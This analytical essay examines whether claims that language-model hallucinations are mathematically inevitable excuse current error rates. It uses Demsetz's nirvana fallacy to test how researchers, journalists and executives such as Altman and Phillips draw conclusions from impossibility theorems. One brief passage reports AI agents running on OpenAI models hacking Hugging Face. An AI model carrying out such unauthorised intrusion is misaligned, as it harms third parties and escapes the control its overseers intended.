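Defenders of current systems sometimes reply that their critics want perfection. The economist Harold Demsetz made a famous version of this complaint about public policy in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He objected to the "nirvana approach", which judges an existing arrangement inefficient because it falls short of an ideal one, and thought that we should compare real alternatives instead. He argued that the nirvana approach makes people prone to three fallacies: that the grass is always greener elsewhere, that lunch can be free, and that people could be different.

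The complaint is valid against anyone who rejects a system merely because it makes some errors. Axbom comes close to this in a short post that dismisses the comparison with human mistakes: "I use a calculator when I want the right answer, ALL THE TIME." If we demand this of a system that answers questions about everything, we are comparing it with something that doesn't exist. Anyone who assumes that a developer could remove every error without losing any right answers also commits the free-lunch fallacy. But Axbom has a point about arithmetic, where the calculator is a real alternative that almost never fails.

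The complaint fails against a demand for fewer errors. GPT-5-mini got about a quarter of SimpleQA wrong, while o4-mini, with about the same knowledge, got three-quarters wrong. Someone who asks why is comparing two real models, as Demsetz recommended. Demsetz also allowed that an ideal can serve as a standard for measuring how far each practical alternative falls short, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz dissecting the nirvana viewpoint* (2021). A critic can therefore measure two chatbots against zero errors without expecting either to reach it.

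The argument from inevitability has the weakness Demsetz criticized. It treats the present system as acceptable because a perfect one is impossible, and leaves out every possibility in between. The defense that users can check every answer also seems to rely on the third fallacy, if checking would require users to be more patient and suspicious than they are.

It is easy to claim to compare real alternatives without doing so. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz himself claimed to compare institutions in his earlier essay on property rights but analyzed only one. Cole calls the essay a perfect example of the nirvana approach. A developer who invokes Demsetz should therefore be able to name the alternatives it considered and give their error rates and costs.

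### Rejecting a technology because it can't be perfect

Some critics conclude that language models are useless, or that governments should ban them, because they will never be free of errors. This is as mistaken as accepting current error rates because zero is impossible. Zero is impossible for every model, whether its error rate is high or low, so its impossibility is no reason to accept or reject a particular rate. The critics' reasoning would also rule out encyclopedias, maps and doctors, because they make errors too.

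Safety regulators weigh an activity's risks against its benefits, even when the risk is death. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) notes that each person in Britain has a yearly risk of around one in a million of being killed by electricity. But electricity also lights and heats homes and runs life-support machines, so it prevents many more deaths than it causes. HSE's framework calls for considering a ban when an activity's benefits can't justify its risks, so regulators need to know both.

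A ban also has side effects. In an example from HSE, people respond to a ban on one solvent by using a more dangerous one. A ban on asking chatbots legal questions would keep some invented cases out of the courts, but it would also leave many people who can't afford a lawyer with no help, or with advice from an online forum. Whether they would be better off is an empirical question, and the answer might differ between asking about a filing deadline and requesting a whole brief.

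A lower bound on a system's error rate can justify restricting the system by proving that the rate is too high, but it can't prove that the rate is low enough. Suppose a hospital can tolerate at most one wrong dose in 1,000, and a theorem shows that a certain kind of system must get at least five in 1,000 wrong. The hospital then knows that it shouldn't let such a system set doses on its own, however much the developer improves it. If the bound were one in 10,000 instead, the hospital would learn nothing about whether the system is safe, because its observed error rate could still be 12%. Even a proof that the rate is too high would apply only to that kind of system and that task, and not to a system that looks up each dose in a pharmacy database and abstains when it finds no entry.

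## Who appeals to inevitability, and what they infer from it

People who call hallucinations inevitable draw different conclusions from it. In a sample of about twenty statements from 2023 to 2026, by researchers, executives, journalists and commentators, nobody argues outright that current error rates are acceptable because zero is impossible. A column by a software executive comes closest. The others describe a limit, tell readers to check the answers, call for better methods or criticize the companies.

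The sample isn't representative. About half of it consists of reactions to the work of one research team at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, and several of the articles repeat the same news story. It contains no court filings or replies to data-protection complaints, where a company answering for a particular false statement has more reason than a researcher to offer an excuse. People may make the argument more often in sales meetings and online discussions than in published articles. The sample therefore shows what kinds of conclusions people draw, but not how common the fallacy is.

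### Living with errors and tolerating them

Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli describe a limit but don't claim that anyone should accept the errors. In an e-mail quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, they wrote that for any language model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". That claim is stronger than their theorem, which is about a ground truth built to defeat the model.

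Banerjee and colleagues go a step further in the title of their paper, *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*. "Live with" could mean accepting that some errors will always occur and preparing for them, as people in Tokyo do for earthquakes by constructing buildings that can withstand them. It could also mean accepting the current error rate, which doesn't follow from the proof. The title fits both readings, so it isn't enough to show that they commit the fallacy.

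Suzuki and colleagues worry about the effect of such phrases. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, they note that an online encyclopedia and a journalist had already presented the theorems as fundamental limits of language models, with the journalist using the words "can't be stopped". They reply that computers are useful for many practical functions even though there are uncountably many functions they cannot compute. They see hallucinations that cause trouble in practice as a reason to work on the data and the algorithm. A developer who blames mathematics for those errors has no reason to examine either.

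Bowen Xu of Temple University asks for more tolerance than the other researchers. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, he considers systems that face an unlimited range of tasks in a future that may not resemble the past. Such a system's next generalization may be wrong, however much it has seen. He illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, but is eventually slaughtered.

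He divides hallucinations into two types. In the first, a model contradicts something in its training data, and developers can in principle correct this. In the second, it generalizes wrongly to something new, which he considers inevitable. He doesn't count outdated knowledge, such as naming Chang'an as the capital of China, as hallucination. He concludes that hallucination is partly a structural feature "to be tolerated", and compares it to optical illusions, which come from the normal workings of human vision.

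Xu stops short of the argument from inevitability, although this sounds like it. He only rejects the view that hallucinations are "categorically unacceptable", which leaves open how many are acceptable and where. He also writes that reducing them remains worthwhile in applied systems with a limited range of tasks, where more data and careful optimization can often make them rare. His case for tolerance is mainly about artificial general intelligence, such as an AI exploring an unfamiliar planet. He doesn't estimate what share of today's errors belongs to the second type. If a chatbot names the wrong author for a well-known book, the right name was almost certainly in its training text, so the error is correctable by Xu's classification.

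Xu's argument is weakest on abstention. He objects that we don't want a machine that says "I don't know" to everything outside its records. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. That is a good objection to abstaining on every new question, but a system can abstain only when its generalization is doubtful. Earlier in the paper, Xu points out that many supposedly inevitable wrong answers are avoidable if the model replies "I don't know". He could answer that a system can't always tell which of its generalizations are doubtful, since the turkey had no doubts either. I think this is correct for some errors, but it doesn't establish how many.

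Xu is also pessimistic about training a second model to detect errors, because the detector would have to generalize too and would make its own mistakes. But a fallible check can still remove many errors, as the two-answer check did on SimpleQA.

The comparison with optical illusions has a similar gap. People with normal eyesight see illusions, but an error with a normal cause can still be unsafe to act on. Pilots, for example, rely on instruments in cloud because their senses can mislead them there.

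### What OpenAI wrote and what the press reported

In OpenAI's post of September 2025, Kalai and colleagues list "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception. They accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable whatever the model's size and search capabilities, but a model can lack an answer without inventing one. They add that identifying its limits may be easier for a small model than for a larger one. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little knowledge has to estimate its confidence. In the later *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as a result of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

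In a post on 5 September 2025, OpenAI published its finding that hallucinations are not inevitable, but much of the press reported the opposite. On 18 September, *Computerworld* ran the headline "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws". According to the article's opening, as quoted in Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025), the cause was mathematical constraints that "cannot be solved through better engineering".

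FlowingData, a site about data and statistics, quotes the three factors that *Computerworld* gave for the inevitability:

- Some information appears only rarely in the training data.
- Some tasks exceed what a model's architecture can represent.
- Some problems, such as breaking strong encryption, are too hard to compute even for a superintelligent system.

The three factors limit how many questions a model can answer correctly, but none of them forces it to state a falsehood. It can abstain when asked about a rare fact. It can sometimes get around a limit of its architecture by writing out intermediate steps, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the letters in "DEEPSEEK", and otherwise it can abstain. If it can't decrypt a message, it can say so.

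Other outlets made similar claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reported that language models "will always hallucinate", but also that they might soon get better at recognizing their own uncertainty. These claims are in tension, because a model that recognizes its uncertainty and abstains doesn't have to make anything up.

The Malaysian newspaper The Star went further in *Chatbots cannot stop making up fake facts, OpenAI researchers admit* (2025). It told readers to "Get used to it" and attributed this advice to the researchers, on the grounds that at least two kinds of falsehood "cannot be eradicated". This is close to the argument from inevitability, since the advice suggests that readers should stop expecting anything better. But in OpenAI's post, the researchers write that they are working hard to reduce hallucinations further, and they propose a change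 in scoring to help. In his December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala also proposed scoring errors below expressions of uncertainty, with the aim of eliminating hallucinations.

The journalists had some basis for calling errors inevitable. The theorems show that calibrated base models must make errors, and the abstract of the *Nature* article calls errors about one-off facts in pretraining "unavoidable". OpenAI's post also says "some errors are inevitable", in a passage about an algorithm that has to guess pets' birthdays from their photos. A reporter who left out the conditions (a model that has only been pretrained, or an algorithm that has to guess) would write a headline like *Computerworld*'s. The word "admits" also makes the result sound like a confession about ChatGPT, when the theorem is about an earlier stage of training.

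The misreading then spread to people who had no reason to distort the research. In *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, the Illinois Institute of Technology's library tells students that "We now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable". Its references include the *Computerworld* article and the paper by Kalai's team, but in that paper the researchers argue against the claim it is meant to support.

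Storchan's French commentary, *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations* ("ChatGPT's business model rests on hallucinations"), attributes a more cynical position to OpenAI. Storchan reads the company's post as an attempt to end the myth of an infallible model and to present the chatbot as a working assistant instead of an encyclopedia. The introduction to the piece adds that false answers are "not really a problem" for the company. That would be an excuse for present error rates if OpenAI had argued it, but the post, which Storchan reproduces in translation, calls hallucinations a fundamental challenge and ranks errors as worse than abstentions. It would be fairer to say that his reading fits OpenAI's conduct better than its statements.

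Storchan's best evidence is the scores on SimpleQA Verified, where GPT-5 got 51%, GPT-5.2 got 39% and GPT-5.4 got 45%. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult programming test, rose from 41.8% to 57.7%. He explains that memorizing individual facts matters less now that the newer models can search the web, and he writes that the theory predicts irreducible hallucinations for exactly this class of facts. But the theorem doesn't determine a score that can fall by 12 points and then recover by six within one company's series of models, and by his own account the developer's priorities have a lot to do with it.

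### Warnings to check, and limits on use

The Illinois Tech library concludes that fact-checking "has thus become an essential step" in research and writing with generative AI. This is good advice, but "thus" overstates how much it depends on the theorem. The error rate makes checking necessary, and inevitability adds only that this need may never disappear completely.

The conclusion in Mind Matters that AI "will always need human guidance" doesn't follow from the inevitability of hallucination either. People let many machines that sometimes fail run without supervision because the failures are rare or harmless enough. An argument for permanent supervision would have to show that hallucinations can't become that rare, not just that some will always occur.

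Checking also has a practical limit. Storchan points out that as AI systems take on longer tasks, their output contains more separate claims, each of which should ideally be checked separately. People can't keep up with that, so he thinks further progress depends on systems that can verify their own answers and reasoning. His conclusion is therefore a reason for more research as well as a warning to users.

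Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, draws a stricter conclusion. He told Scientific American that there is "no way to guarantee the factuality of what is generated" and that we should reconsider when, where and how we deploy language models. He recommends using them to generate ideas and combining them with human or software verifiers to solve problems. He infers restrictions from the lack of a guarantee, much as the hospital in the earlier example would restrict use if the lowest achievable error rate were too high.

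Kambhampati doesn't base this claim on the computability proof. He thinks the proof seems accurate but is too broad to explain particular errors, because it concerns difficult problems that computers will never be able to solve, while language models also hallucinate in response to simple requests. Kambhampati, a critic of the technology, and Suzuki's more optimistic group agree that the theorem doesn't explain the errors people actually see.

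Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute and his co-authors Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell also want to restrict what language models are used for. They suggest using a model to convert material the user supplies from one form into another, rather than relying on it as a store of knowledge. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, describes this proposal in an article that divides researchers into those who see hallucinations as a bug and those who see them as "a feature to accept or even embrace".

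However, the feature doesn't quote anyone who accepts present error rates. Its examples of the second view are the proof by Ziwei Xu's group and a proposal from Peking University to treat hallucinations as adversarial examples, or inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. It also gives hallucination rates of 2.5% to 8.5% for popular models on Vectara's leaderboard and 69% to 88% for legal questions in a Stanford study. Hallucination would be equally inevitable at 2.5% and at 88%, but a lawyer who accepted the rates in the Stanford study would be accepting far more errors.

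Amr Awadallah, Vectara's chief executive, gave Scientific American a different reason why errors persist. He said that models train on far more text than they can store, so they fill in the gaps, and that making them larger would also make them slower, more expensive and worse for the environment. Pointing to these drawbacks is a better kind of argument than claiming impossibility. It also suits his business, since Vectara was developing tools to detect and correct hallucinations.

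When he said this in April 2024, the lowest rates on Vectara's leaderboard were around 3% to 5%. By August 2025 they were 0.6% to 0.9%. Changes to the detector may account for part of the fall, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable. But anyone who took 3% to be the mathematical limit in 2024 was probably wrong.

Some people judged errors by how the output would be used before any of the impossibility theorems appeared. In June 2023 Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist in Delhi who was trying to get AI systems to invent South Asian recipes, raised hallucinations with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a public event. According to Fortune (2023), Bagler guessed that hallucinations in ChatGPT were "still acceptable", but called a hallucinated recipe "a serious problem". A single wrong ingredient could make a dish inedible. His judgment depends on what an error does in each case,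 not on whether errors are inevitable. Altman said he was optimistic that the problem would improve, and did not claim that nobody could fix it.

### The closest thing to an excuse

Steve Phillips, co-founder of the market research company Zappi, comes nearest to the fallacy in his TechRadar column *Think AI hallucinations are bad? Here's why you're wrong*. He argues that a language model that never hallucinates "is simply not possible" and that "Demanding perfection and accuracy from a system is a human flaw". He says readers should reset their expectations and see errors as "inherent and not a fatal defect".

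The second quotation adds "accuracy" to "perfection", which matters because a customer can demand accuracy without demanding perfection. Nobody can reasonably demand a system that never errs, but the impossibility of perfection is no objection to demanding one that is right 99% of the time.

The error in Phillips' own example was avoidable. He asked a model to assess customer reviews of his company, Zappi, and it attributed poor performance to failures in "electricity structure systems". It had confused the company with an unrelated one of the same name that makes chargers for electric cars. After he supplied clearer context, the model gave accurate results, so no theorem had made the error inevitable.

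He also credits OpenAI's research for his account of why models guess, but in their post, OpenAI's researchers reject his claim that every model must hallucinate.

Even so, Phillips doesn't make the whole argument from inevitability in the column. He calls it good news that developers are reducing the rate, which suggests he doesn't consider the current rate acceptable. He also recommends reviewing the answers and their sources, giving the model reliable material to work from, and writing specific prompts. One of his suggested prompts tells the model to say it doesn't know when it isn't completely sure, though he warns that models often ignore such instructions. The SimpleQA experiments partly support his advice, since an instruction that explained the scoring helped all four models.

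In effect, he argues that businesses should expect errors and use language models anyway, with precautions. That may be sensible for market research. To defend it, he would need to show that the tools do more good than harm once a business has paid for the checking, and that does not follow from the impossibility of perfection.

### Altman on accidents and "bad things"

At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in September 2026, Altman said that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology", as reported in The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). This sounds like an appeal to inevitability, but he was talking about AI accidents in general. He also named the US Federal Aviation Administration and National Transportation Safety Board as models for the industry, because he wanted AI companies to learn from accidents as quickly as aviation does.

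The remark came after AI agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. Financial Express' *‘Trust us’: Billionaire Sam Altman hits back at AI debate ‘framing’* quotes Altman calling the hack "bad" and "not what we want our technology to do". He later clarified that he wasn't equating it with a plane crash, which he called "a much worse thing". He said that learning from small accidents might help the industry avoid ones on that scale.

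Altman moved from "some accidents are unavoidable" to "we should learn from each one". That doesn't excuse the present number of accidents, because learning from them is meant to reduce it. Aviation is also a poor example for anyone who wants to use inevitability as an excuse, because investigators examine each crash to find out how to prevent the next, even though some crashes may be unavoidable.

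The following month, he told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it, according to Cybernews' *Sam Altman’s AI harms remark draws fierce backlash*. This time he did ask people to accept harm, but his reason was the benefits of AI, not the impossibility of avoiding harm. УНІАН's *Глава OpenAI розповів, чим світу доведеться пожертвувати заради переваг ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on the same interview, adds that he expects AI to do orders of magnitude more good than harm. He also called catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control over AI, unacceptable.

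Altman's critics mostly attacked what his argument left open. Senator Bernie Sanders asked which bad things Altman meant, and listed mass unemployment and a surveillance state among the possibilities. J. B. Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, objected to Altman deciding on everyone's behalf. The software company Proton wrote that Altman was happy to accept bad things "as long as they happen to you". These are the right objections to an argument from benefits, which needs to specify the harms and who suffers them, and they apply whether or not zero harm is possible.

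### Sceptics who use the same premise

Critics of language models also appeal to inevitability. In 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said of hallucination, "This isn't fixable", as quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots will never stop making stuff up*. She wasn't relying on the theorems, the first of which appeared months later. In that remark, she makes a claim about the technology's limits but doesn't conclude that people should reject it.

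Nobody in the sample argues that we should abandon language models because they can't be perfect. Some people may still hold this view, since a sample centered on a few research results will miss people who also dislike the technology for other reasons.

A more common mistake among critics is to treat a particular rate as inevitable. The commentary site Live in the Future wrote that the *Nature* article explained why GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was "structurally inevitable". The site meant this as criticism, but the claim would also excuse the developer, who can hardly be blamed for a rate that the structure of the technology makes unavoidable.

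The figure wasn't inevitable, though, because Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 28% on the same test several months earlier. The *Nature* article is about scoring that rewards guessing, and developers can resist that incentive.

Other critics avoid this mistake. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reports that some researchers think nobody will ever fully fix hallucinations. But it opens by claiming that AI makers "could do more" to limit them and are putting speed and scale first. Both claims can be true, and only the second matters for judging the companies.

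The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* criticizes the industry for reducing errors only moderately in the three years after ChatGPT's release, a result it calls "woefully inadequate" for serious work across the economy. That judgment may be too harsh, but it is about the actual error rate and a particular kind of use, so evidence about either could change it.

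The word "hallucination" may make excuses easier. The Scientific American opinion piece *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that treating these programs as agents can shift blame away from the people who write and use them. "The model hallucinated" makes the error sound like something that happened to the model, and leaves out the company that chose to release a model that guesses when it doesn't know. The business school IMD makes the error sound even more unavoidable by calling hallucination "a Gödelian inevitability". But its commentary makes an exception for a system that says "I don't know", and whether a chatbot does so depends largely on how its developer trained it.
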